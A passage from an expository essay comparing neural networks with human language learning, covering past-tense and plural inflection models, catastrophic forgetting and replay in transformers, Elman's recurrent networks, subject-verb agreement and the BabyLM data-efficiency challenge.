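Kirov and Cotterell returned to the problem with an encoder-decoder, a design from machine translation. One recurrent network reads the verb sound by sound. A second writes the past tense sound by sound, using attention to draw on the first network's states, so nobody has to supply a list of candidate answers. Each sound has a learned vector, and the order of the sounds matters, so "algal" and "algalgal" no longer have the same representation. "Slit" and "silt" use the same four vectors in a different order.

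The network calculates the probability of a past tense y, made up of the sounds y1, y2 and so on, for a verb x as a product:

P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | y1, x) × … × P(stop | y, x)

Each sound thus depends on the sounds already written, which probably helps to prevent blends. Suppose a network gives "spling" a 50% chance of a vowel change and a 50% chance of an added "-ed". If it makes the two choices independently, as the separate output units of 1986 did, a quarter of its answers will be "splanged". A network that writes one sound at a time can give "-ed" a very low probability once it has written "splang".

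Kirov and Cotterell used 4,039 verbs, of which 168 were irregular, and held out a tenth of them for the final test. The network got 98.9% of the held-out regular verbs right and 28.6% of the held-out irregulars. Its errors on irregular verbs were all regularizations like "throwed", which a person who had never heard "threw" would probably say too, so the second figure is less bad than it looks. The network produced no blends. Of the five irregulars it got right, three were "retold", "partook" and "withdrew", whose base verbs it had seen in training, and a fourth was "slung", which is like "flung".

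A second version learned four inflections at once, with a tag in the input to show which one to produce. It reached about the same accuracy faster, which suggests that it used sound patterns common to all four. With the training mix held constant, the researchers saw no clear overall dip in performance on irregular verbs, but the model went back and forth between forms of individual verbs, such as "clinged" and "clung", before settling. Some studies have found similar swings in children.

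The network's advantage over a rule-based system was smaller than these results suggest. Kirov and Cotterell compared it with a program by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that derives rules from examples and scores each rule for reliability. The program got every held-out regular verb right but no irregular verb, not even those it had trained on. Over all held-out verbs, it scored 94.5% and the network 95.1%. The program's failure on irregular verbs may depend on the setup. When Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann (2022) ran the same program on a slightly larger set of verbs in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection*, it got 38% of the held-out irregulars right, more than any network they trained.

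### Agreement with people on invented verbs

A model of human speakers should also reproduce people's uncertainty. Albright and Hayes had collected past tenses for 58 invented verbs, such as "rife", for which some people say "rifed" and others "rofe". Kirov and Cotterell used a rank correlation to compare the share of people who produced each form with the probability the network gave it. This correlation is 1 if the two measures rank the forms in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the network, it was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule program.

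These figures came from a single trained network. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same design 20 times from different random starting weights. All the networks learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. A network usually gave over 98% of the probability to one answer, so tiny differences in what was left could change the ranking greatly.

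Perhaps each network should count as one speaker, since people differ too. Corkery and colleagues tried this by pooling the answers of 50 networks. The correlation with the human data was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones, and the rule program fitted the data better than the networks did on six of eight measures. Stopping the training early raised the correlations to 0.47 and 0.50, but at that point the networks got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right. No adult speaker does that badly, so stopping early does not make the networks good models of people.

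German plurals are a harder test, because German has five common ways to form the plural and none of them covers most nouns. In a 2020 study described by Wiemerslage and colleagues, Kate McCurdy, Sharon Goldwater and Adam Lopez gave 24 invented nouns to 150 German speakers and to networks of Kirov and Cotterell's design. Half the nouns rhymed with real words. People used the rare ending "-s" more often for nouns that did not rhyme, as one would expect if it were the default, whereas the networks used it more often for nouns that did. The networks also overused "-e", the most common ending for nouns of the kind tested. The networks' answers correlated weakly with people's, between 0.05 and 0.33 for the four endings listed. McCurdy and colleagues concluded that such networks still extend whichever pattern is most frequent.

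Transformers do somewhat better. Wiemerslage and colleagues compared one with four kinds of recurrent network, this time using people's ratings of how acceptable each form sounded. For English, the transformer's correlation with the ratings was 0.58 for both regular and irregular forms, compared with 0.50 and 0.49 for the rule program. For German, it reached 0.71 on "-s", and like people, it gave "-s" a higher probability when the noun did not rhyme. But the plurals it produced differed from people's, with too many in "-e". Across all the networks and types of inflection, accuracy on real words was not clearly related to agreement with people.

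Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, examined how a transformer's behavior depends on the verbs in its training data. In their main experiments, the networks got at least 93% of unseen regular verbs right and 0 to 22% of unseen irregulars. They then varied the number of regular verbs in each pass through the training data while keeping the number of irregulars at 129. The table gives the results for their basic design.

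| Regular verbs per pass | Share of all verbs | Unseen regulars correct | Unseen irregulars correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 283 | 69% | 77.0% | 21.0% |
| 129 | 50% | 72.7% | 23.0% |
| 48 | 27% | 58.7% | 32.0% |

This is a clear improvement on the 1993 network, which hardly generalized when regular verbs were in the minority. But the regular pattern still weakens as it becomes less common, and according to Marcus, a default should not depend on its frequency.

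On the invented English verbs, the correlation between the networks' regular answers and people's ranged from −0.19 to 0.70, depending on the training setup. The networks' answers for a given verb also varied less than people's. People produced at least some irregular forms for 57 of the 58 verbs, while one of the two best-fitting transformers gave only the regular form for 27 of them and the other did so for 36. Ma and Gao thought the networks had learned something abstract about which verbs are regular, partly because they could often label unseen verbs correctly. But they thought the networks did not fit human behavior well enough to be good cognitive models.

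### An irregular pattern in Spanish

A study of Spanish verbs shows that a network can learn a pattern in real words and still extend it differently than people do. The verb "poner" (to put) has a g in "pongo" (I put) but not in the other forms of the ordinary present tense, such as "pones" and "pone". All six forms of the subjunctive, which is used for wishes and doubts, also have the g, as in "ponga" and "pongas". Neither sound nor meaning explains why "pongo" shares its g with the subjunctive.

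Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, trained five transformer designs on Spanish verbs. When only 10% of the training verbs had the irregular pattern, roughly as in real Spanish, the basic design learned it only in part, while three others learned it properly. Those three did not give sequence positions to the grammatical labels in the input, such as "first person" and "singular", so the order of the labels made no difference.

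The researchers then used 15 invented verbs from an earlier experiment with 107 Spanish speakers. Each speaker had seen two forms of a verb and supplied a third. The figures are the percentages of answers with the expected stem, for networks trained with 10% of such verbs.

| | "I" form, like "pongo" | Subjunctive forms, like "pongas" |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Three designs with unordered labels | 0–4% | 79–88% |
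| Two designs with ordered labels | 47–50% | 47–50% |

All five designs scored higher on average than the speakers, but none behaved like them. The speakers extended the pattern most readily to the "I" form, while the three designs that had learned the real verbs best almost never used it there. Those three seem to have generalized a simpler pattern in which the special stem marks the subjunctive.

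The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues point out. The invented verbs alternated between sounds in ways that no Spanish verb does, as in "bus-" and "but-", so the networks may have struggled with the sounds rather than the pattern. Each network also trained on only 232 verbs, far fewer than an adult knows. Linguists disagree about whether Spanish speakers have this pattern in their heads at all.

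### Invented words in large language models

The networks described so far were all trained from scratch on lists of inflected words. Pretrained large language models now do about as well as people on simple wug tests. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and 160 people on the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each of four languages. BERT failed almost completely, but the other five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 3, did not differ significantly from people overall. In English the five did better than people, who scored 84.8%, and Mistral scored 100%. The models did worst in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four languages, and the researchers think this is mainly because there is less Catalan text to train on.

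All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the good results should hold for current ones. But the test was easy. Pantelidou and colleagues made their nouns by changing the first consonant of real ones, as in "rospital" and "bocket", so a model could succeed by imitating the plural of "hospital" or "pocket". They also accepted only regular plurals and marked "sungi" wrong as the plural of "sungus", although some people gave that answer and it is natural by analogy with "fungi". Their scores therefore measure how often a model follows the standard pattern, not how closely it resembles people.

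Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, avoided the problem of similar spelling by inventing vectors instead of words. They studied how three small language models choose between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word's first sound. Using only words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana", they found a direction in the space of word vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest. This direction also correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", including all 41 in one model.

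Next, they generated 500 random vectors that statistically resembled those of real words, and moved each one along this direction. The models' choice shifted from "a" to "an" as the vectors moved, even though the vectors did not correspond to any word in training. So the models cannot simply have memorized which article goes with which word. Similar tests worked for choices between word forms in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

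When the researchers asked the models directly whether the invented word began with a vowel sound, however, the answers did not reliably follow the same direction. A model's answers about sounds are therefore a poor guide to what it uses when writing. Kim and Lee call the behavior rule-like but do not claim that the models apply a symbolic rule. Choosing between "a" and "an" is also simpler than forming the past tense, because no irregular words compete with the general pattern.

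### Which objections depended on the old design

Pinker and Prince were right about how the 1986 model encoded words, but their objections to that encoding do not apply to a network that reads sounds in order. Low accuracy and the need for a separate network for each inflection were also specific to that model. Any system given only sounds cannot tell "write" from "right". Pinker and Prince's own rule learner would have had the same problem, and Kirov and Cotterell note that an extra marker in the input would solve it.

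The two sides explained blends differently. McClelland attributed them to the missing hidden layer, and Marcus to the lack of a process that copies the verb. Networks with a hidden layer still produced blends in the 1990s. The encoder-decoder produced none on held-out verbs, even though it has no built-in rule for copying, so an explicit rule is not necessary to avoid them. But Marcus can point out that attention gives the network a way to fetch the verb's sounds. When Wiemerslage and colleagues removed attention from their encoder-decoder, accuracy on unseen regular verbs fell from 97% to 83%. Testing his broader argument about copying therefore requires material less familiar than English verbs.

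The objection that networks do not generalize as people do has held up much better, despite changes in how words are encoded, how the networks are designed and which languages are tested. The gap between networks and people has narrowed, however. The objection counts against these networks as theories of how people inflect words, which is Pinker's scientific question, but not against their ability to do the task.

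The criticism still applies, but that doesn't establish the rule-and-memory theory. Albright and Hayes found that people's regular answers also depend on what a verb sounds like, which a rule that treats all verbs alike does not predict. Their program accounts for this by using many rules of different reliability, which makes it harder to tell apart from a network that has learned the same regularities. A transformer now matches people's ratings of the English verbs slightly better than the program does.

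## Forgetting old knowledge when learning something new

The past-tense networks trained on their lists of verbs repeatedly. People often learn one thing, stop practicing it and move on to the next. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen tested whether a network could also do this without forgetting the first thing, and found that it could not, for a reason unrelated to grammar or symbols.

### Two sets of sums

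*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes McCloskey and Cohen's first experiment. They taught an ordinary backpropagation network the 17 sums of single digits that include a 1, such as 1 + 6 and 9 + 1. Once it had learned them thoroughly, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2 and kept testing it on the first set. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

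People forget too, so a second experiment followed a design that psychologists had used with people in 1959. Participants learned to answer each nonsense syllable with an adjective, such as "regal" for "dax", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. In the network's version, extra input units indicated which list to use. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) describes both results. People could still recall more than half of the first list after their learning of the second leveled off, while the network lost virtually all of the first list before it got anything on the second right.

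Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input as their output. In these models, an item counts as familiar if the network reproduces it well. Ratcliff also found that as learning went on, the networks did not steadily get better at distinguishing studied items from new ones, and sometimes got worse. According to a later explanation that French describes, a network that has learned to copy enough patterns will copy almost any pattern, so everything seems familiar.

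These tests may exaggerate the loss. Other researchers found that even when a network failed every old item, it could often relearn the whole set very quickly, so some of the knowledge must have survived in its weights. But later work showed that networks sometimes lost more of the old knowledge than this.

### Why one task damages another

A network with three input units and one output unit is enough to show why forgetting happens. Its output is the weighted sum of its inputs, all weights start at 0, and it learns by the delta rule. Task A switches on the first and second inputs and requires an output of 1. Task B switches on the first and third inputs and requires an output of −1. Both tasks therefore use the weight from the first input.

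| | Shared weight | A's own weight | B's own weight | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After then learning B | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| After alternating A and B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

When training on B begins, the output is 0.5 but should be −1. The rule lowers both active weights by 0.75, which corrects the output for B but makes the output for A wrong. Each change depends only on the error for B, not on the harm to A. Backpropagation has the same property, because it calculates the gradient from the current examples alone.

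The last row shows that the network has enough capacity for both tasks. If training alternates between them, training on A corrects the shared weight whenever training on B moves it too far, and the weights settle at values that work for both.

A distributed representation makes forgetting worse because each example uses many of the same weights as the others. In the early 1990s, French reduced forgetting by making the patterns sparser, so that fewer units were active and the patterns overlapped less. This worked as long as there were not too many patterns to learn. But overlap also lets a network generalize, so a network with sparser patterns generalizes less well. McClelland and colleagues trained a network on facts about plants and animals, then added a sparrow and taught the network only that it is a bird. The network gave the sparrow a representation like those of the robin and the canary,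 and so got other facts about the sparrow right without being trained on them.

### Two learning systems in the brain

McClelland and colleagues accepted the result and used it to explain how the brain organizes memory. They proposed that the brain has complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus reactivates recent memories from time to time, so that the neocortex learns them gradually, in between other material.

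Part of the evidence came from amnesia. After surgery removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue, the patient known as HM could hardly form new memories of events. HM also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation but seemed to have kept much older ones. In two studies of rats, damage to the hippocampus within a day of an experience left no sign of the memory, while later damage did much less harm. These results would be expected if memories gradually come to depend on the neocortex.

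The researchers then taught their plant-and-animal network that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they presented only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned them more slowly but with barely any interference.

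On this reply, a backpropagation network can still be a model of the neocortex, but not of human memory as a whole. The reply also makes old memories necessary for new learning, and a network may no longer have access to its old training data. In 1995 Anthony Robins found a way around this by feeding random inputs to a trained network, recording its outputs and mixing these input-output pairs with the new material. The pairs roughly preserved the network's earlier behavior, although real examples worked better. French and another group later built systems of two networks that exchanged such input-output pairs, and these systems forgot gradually.

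Animals may also forget old knowledge when they learn something new. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8 seconds. When the delay went back to 40 seconds, they adjusted no faster than before, as if they had forgotten the first delay. Rats that had learned both delays together switched between them easily. Rats have a hippocampus, so having one does not seem to protect every kind of learning from this forgetting.

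### Forgetting in transformers

Developers of large language models mostly avoid the problem by shuffling the training data, so that arithmetic, French and computer code alternate throughout pretraining, much like tasks A and B in the last row of the table. The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model, and new information goes into the input instead.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) likens the weights to the neocortex and in-context learning to the hippocampus. The analogy is apt but incomplete. On McClelland and colleagues' account, the brain gradually transfers recent memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex. A language model in ordinary use has no such process, so developers have to train it further to store new knowledge in its weights, which again puts old knowledge at risk.

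Transformers are also at risk of forgetting old tasks when they learn new ones. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with two million weights on four tasks, one after another: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed, much as in the 1989 experiments.

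The researchers then repeated the experiment with replay. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model, had it generate examples of the earlier tasks and mixed these into the training. The model no longer forgot the earlier tasks. The method resembles Robins's, but a language model can supply better material because it has learned to generate text like its training data.

### Further training of pretrained models

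Pretraining on a wide range of material should itself reduce forgetting. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington reported in 1993 that interference disappeared if a network had first trained on random samples from a highly regular domain. New items were then so similar to old ones that learning them did little damage to what the network already knew.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured how much models forget under common training methods. They tested almost 30 models before and after further training and counted the questions that went from right to wrong, correcting for lucky guesses. An average score can hide such losses, since a model may forget one fact and learn another. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, but it was greater on questions about culture. Developers have good reason to choose data and settings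 that limit forgetting, so these results probably show what careful training can achieve.

Controlled experiments have compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Reinforcement learning barely changed its scores on unrelated tests, while supervised fine-tuning that reached similar skill on the new tasks lowered them substantially.

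Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model gives answer y the probability p₀(y) and the new one gives it p(y), the divergence for one question is

D = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose the original model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. If training changes these to 60% and 40%, D is 0.02. If it changes them to 90% and 10%, D is 0.51. The average of D over the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

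Reinforcement learning tends to keep D small because it trains the model on answers it already produces. Training on supplied answers can make D much larger. But in the image experiment, supervised training on correct answers chosen to keep D as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers mattered more than the learning method.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Supervised training caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data. Smaller weight changes also reduced forgetting, but did not bring the model to the same level on the new task. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), supervised training disrupted more of a model's existing circuits than reinforcement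 learning did, but taught the new task faster.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that supervised training inherently causes forgetting. They trained a 7-billion-weight model to use software tools, with various learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples behind each change to the weights). With lower values of both, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on old abilities. They also found settings for supervised training that matched reinforcement learning on the new task, with essentially no loss elsewhere, in the case where Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from supervised training.

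They also compared supervised training with self-distillation, in which the model produces its own answer while a copy of the model that can see a correct example guides each step. For each method, they chose the settings with the best combined result on new and old tasks. The figures are in percentage points.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on old tasks | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss on old tasks |
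|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Training on the model's own answers is not necessary to avoid forgetting, but the bar exam results show that it can help. When supervised training was limited to a two-point loss on old tasks, its gain on the exam fell to 7.3 points. Finding training settings that limit forgetting also requires testing the old abilities, because neither the error on the new task nor the distance the weights had moved was a useful warning sign.

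Most of the damage was to tasks that required the model to write something, such as code. Multiple-choice scores held up better. Some of the knowledge may therefore remain but be harder to retrieve, much like in the 1980s networks that relearned old items quickly.

### Model size and spare capacity

Larger models do not reliably forget less. They tended to forget less in Harmon and colleagues' comparison, and *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports the same for models that control robots. But *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite for language models, and *CapTrack* (2026) finds no consistent relation. When Joshi and colleagues doubled the size of their model to 14 billion weights, catastrophic forgetting still occurred with poor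 settings but not with good ones.

Spare capacity may explain part of the disagreement. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so even a large one may have little room left after very long training on a great deal of text. Marek and colleagues compared two small models that learned Spanish after pretraining. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve only by getting worse at English, even with replay.

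### A workaround with costs

Developers have worked around McCloskey and Cohen's objection but have not answered it. Ordinary backpropagation still changes shared weights without taking earlier tasks into account, and a small transformer that learns tasks one after another still loses its ability to do the earlier ones. Pretraining, replay and small weight changes can make this loss mild, so the objection no longer shows that a network cannot learn new material without catastrophic forgetting. However, it still counts against a single backpropagation network as a theory of human memory, since people do not need to review everything they know whenever they learn something.

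Developers still use replay. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The team mixed the new training material with some of Nemotron's original data and with answers Nemotron had generated, partly to preserve the model's ability to hold conversations and follow instructions.

Another approach is to freeze a model's weights and improve the agent by revising the instructions and software around the model. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) examines agents of this kind. This counts as continual learning under the definition in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which requires only that a system become more competent as the world changes. Such an agent cannot overwrite the knowledge in its weights, but it also cannot combine new experiences with old ones until its understanding of both changes, which McClelland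 and colleagues thought was the function of the neocortex.

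## Sentence structure and how much data it takes to learn

A speaker can form a past tense by looking at only one word, but sentences are harder because words that depend on each other can be far apart. In "Boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" is plural because of "boys", although the singular "Mary" is nearer. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1950s that a grammar has to describe phrases and clauses, because word order alone does not explain such patterns. He later argued that children hear too little speech to discover this structure without innate knowledge of what a grammar can look like. Networks have done much better at handling sentence structure than at learning from as little data as a child gets.

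### Predicting the next word

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word of a sentence, which is still the main task in pretraining language models. After every word, the network copies the activation of each hidden unit into a matching context unit. The context units feed back into the hidden layer together with the next word, so the hidden layer's response to each word also depends on a trace of the earlier ones.

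Elman wrote a program that produced 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word had its own input unit, which gave no clue to its meaning or part of speech, and nothing marked the boundaries between sentences. Several words can usually follow a given beginning, so the network could not predict the next word exactly. The best it could do was activate each possible next word in proportion to how often it occurs there. After six passes through the sentences, its outputs were close to those proportions.

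Elman then averaged the hidden activations for each word and arranged the words in a tree, grouping those with similar averages. The tree separated nouns from verbs. It divided verbs by whether they take an object, and nouns into living and lifeless things, with smaller groups for humans, animals, food and breakable objects. A colleague, Tony Plate, warned that averaging might produce such groups even without learning, because hidden activations also reflect the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow similar words. Elman then grouped the roughly 27,000 individual occurrences without averaging and got the same tree, with every occurrence under the right word.

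In another test, Elman replaced "man" with the invented word "zog" and ran the new sentences through the trained network without further learning. The activations for "zog" had the same relationship to those for other words as the activations for "man" had. The network had learned nothing about the input unit for "zog", so this similarity must have come from the preceding words. This doesn't show that the network could use a new word, and Marcus later found that a network of this type could not extend sentences like "a rose is a rose" to a new noun.

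### Agreement across a clause

Three-word sentences have little structure to discover. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) used a small artificial language whose relative clauses could contain further relative clauses. The language had singular and plural nouns, and verbs that required, allowed or forbade an object.

After "boys who Mary chases", the next verb must be plural to agree with "boys". The verb "chases" normally needs an object after it, but must not have one here because "boys" is already its object. The trained network handled both the agreement and the missing object correctly.

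Elman looked for the mechanism in the hidden activations. The activations for "boy who boys chase" and "boys who boys chase" differed along one direction until the main verb, then converged because it no longer mattered whether the subject was singular or plural. Neither full sentence was in the training data. The network represented a relative clause with much the same sequence of activations as a main clause, shifted to a different region of the activation space. These representations became unreliable after about three levels of embedding.

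The network learned all this only when Elman trained it on simple sentences first and then raised the share of complex ones in steps to 75%. It failed when it was given the full mixture from the start. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, suggested that starting with immature abilities in childhood may likewise help people learn language.

A critic could still say that the network tracked word sequences but did not capture sentence structure. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, showed that a network of Elman's type can learn to imitate a finite-state grammar perfectly. Such a grammar has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another with each word. Chomsky had argued in 1957 that no grammar of this kind can describe English.

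One of Elman's sentences, "Boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", shows the difficulty. The verbs match the nouns in reverse order: dogs chase, girls see and boys hear. With n unfinished clauses, each with a singular or plural subject, there are 2ⁿ combinations to distinguish, so any fixed number of states is too few beyond some depth of nesting. A symbolic system can instead put unfinished clauses on a stack and take them off one at a time.

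But people quickly lose track of nested clauses too. Elman's example, "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away", is grammatical but very hard to understand. People find some equally complex sentences easier when the meaning helps, so their limit is not a fixed depth. Elman wanted a model with soft limits like these. The network's gradual breakdown therefore counts against it as a description of ideal English, but not necessarily as a model of English speakers.

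### Remembering how a sentence began

In *The Next Word* (The New Yorker, 2019), Seabrook describes sending Pinker a sample of GPT-2's prose. Pinker called it "superficially plausible gobbledygook". He said the model was "amnesic for how it began a phrase or sentence", so it would not consistently complete one with the right agreement, let alone make sense.

This diagnosis fits a recurrent network like Elman's better than it fits GPT-2, which can attend directly to the first word if it has learned to in training.

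In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested whether LSTMs could learn subject-verb agreement. They cut off Wikipedia sentences before a verb and had an LSTM decide whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the keys to the cabinet", for example, the verb has to be "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. A network trained specifically on this task made errors in fewer than 1% of all cases, though it made more when nouns of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. A network trained only to predict words did much worse, and the researchers concluded that word prediction did not provide enough information for learning agreement.

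That conclusion did not last long. In 2018 Kristina Gulordava, Linzen and colleagues tested LSTMs trained only to predict words in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. The networks usually chose the right verb form, even in grammatical but meaningless sentences modeled on Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", where they could not rely on meaning. In Italian they did almost as well as people.

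McCoy (2023) examined text by GPT-2 that did not simply repeat its training data. The grammar and word forms were usually correct, but the text fairly often had problems of meaning, such as self-contradiction. Pinker was therefore mostly wrong about agreement and partly right about coherence. When Seabrook had GPT-2 continue a passage of Pinker's criticism, almost no one who read the result could tell where Pinker's words ended.

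Pinker also objected that speakers start with a meaning and an intention and put them into words, whereas GPT-2 only continued a text. Doing well on a grammar test would not rebut this objection.

### Minimal pairs

Researchers test many constructions at once with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A language model computes the probability of each sentence word by word, much as the encoder-decoder did with the sounds of a past tense. It passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The most commonly used collection, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and guessing would score 50%.

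*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) discusses some doubts about the method. A sentence's probability depends mostly on its meaning, and using pairs with nearly the same meaning helps cancel this out. But people can also judge a sentence on its own, so a network that passes the paired test has met a lower standard. The human scores are also less reliable than they look. They come from 20 people who each judged 335 pairs, while a network judges all 67,000. Individuals gave the expected answer a little under 90% of the time, and their pooled judgments matched it 96% of the time.

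### How much language a child hears

Success on these tests does not answer the objection about how much data networks need. According to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite, children process sentences much like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion word pieces. Even allowing for pieces shorter than a word, that is roughly half a million times what a five-year-old has heard.

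But this comparison exaggerates how much text a network needs to learn grammar, because a language model also has to learn facts, mathematics and programming from the same text. Researchers have to train networks on less text to measure how much grammar alone requires.

That is the purpose of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that started in 2023. It limits entrants to 100 million words, or to 10 million in a smaller division. The organizers provide a 100-million-word collection that includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories and 20 million of film subtitles (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The rest is adult conversation and an encyclopedia in simple English. Entrants may also assemble their own text.

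The table shows some of the BLiMP scores that Bazin and colleagues compare.

| Network or people | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | – | just under 90% |

These are impressive scores for so little text. Ten times as much data raised GPT-BERT's score by only five points, and Bazin and colleagues conclude that networks learn much of what they will learn about grammar from the first 10 million words. Where they still do badly after that, training on up to 100 million words helps little.

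GPT-BERT and ELC-BERT learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, and GPT-BERT also learns to predict the next word. Networks that use both sides do better on BLiMP than those that only predict the next word. A listener does not have that advantage, because they have not yet heard the rest of the sentence.

GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, is also less like a child than you would expect from its word count. The early rounds let entrants repeat the same text as often as they liked, while a child hears each conversation only once. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text was speech to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by another language model that had trained on far more than 100 million words.

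### The latest BabyLM rounds

In 2025 the organizers limited how many words a network could process, counting repeats, to 100 million in the 10-million-word division and a billion in the others. Many entrants tried presenting the text in order of difficulty, as Elman had, but changing the network's design or training goal worked better. Bazin and colleagues report that ordering text by hand has not consistently helped in any round, although letting the network's own progress determine the order has.

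Two divisions let networks learn from more than text. In one, which was new that year, networks could get feedback from a larger language model, and in the other they also trained on pictures. Networks trained only on text still generally scored higher. This result is better evidence about the training methods than about children, because nobody has yet worked out how to make such small networks benefit much from pictures or conversation.

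Charpentier and colleagues also considered testing the networks with instructions in the input, but found the training data too small for reliable in-context learning. Earlier research had found that the induction heads needed for in-context learning develop only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion word pieces. With present methods, a network therefore acquires this fast way of learning only after training on far more words than a child hears.

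*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a division for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 round. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the highest English BLiMP score in that division at the time of writing. Its own French network scored 85.97% on a test of Quebec French, but the two tests contain different sentences. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest that attracted 18 teams. Its two best networks were again of the kind that uses text on both sides of a word. These results do not suggest a large improvement in grammar since 2024.

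The organizers have also started to test how humanlike the networks are. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the 2026 tests compare the networks' predictions with people's reading times, and the networks' word learning with children's. These comparisons bear more directly on how people learn language than a score for correct answers does.

### The cases behind Chomsky's argument

BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, whereas Chomsky's argument concerns ones that children may rarely hear. The standard example is the yes-or-no question. To turn "The boy is happy" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who had heard only short sentences could conclude that the first "is" moves, or that the "is" of the main clause moves. The two rules give different results for "The boy who is sleeping is happy":

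- Moving the main-clause "is" gives "Is the boy who is sleeping happy?"
- Moving the first "is" gives "Is the boy who sleeping is happy?"

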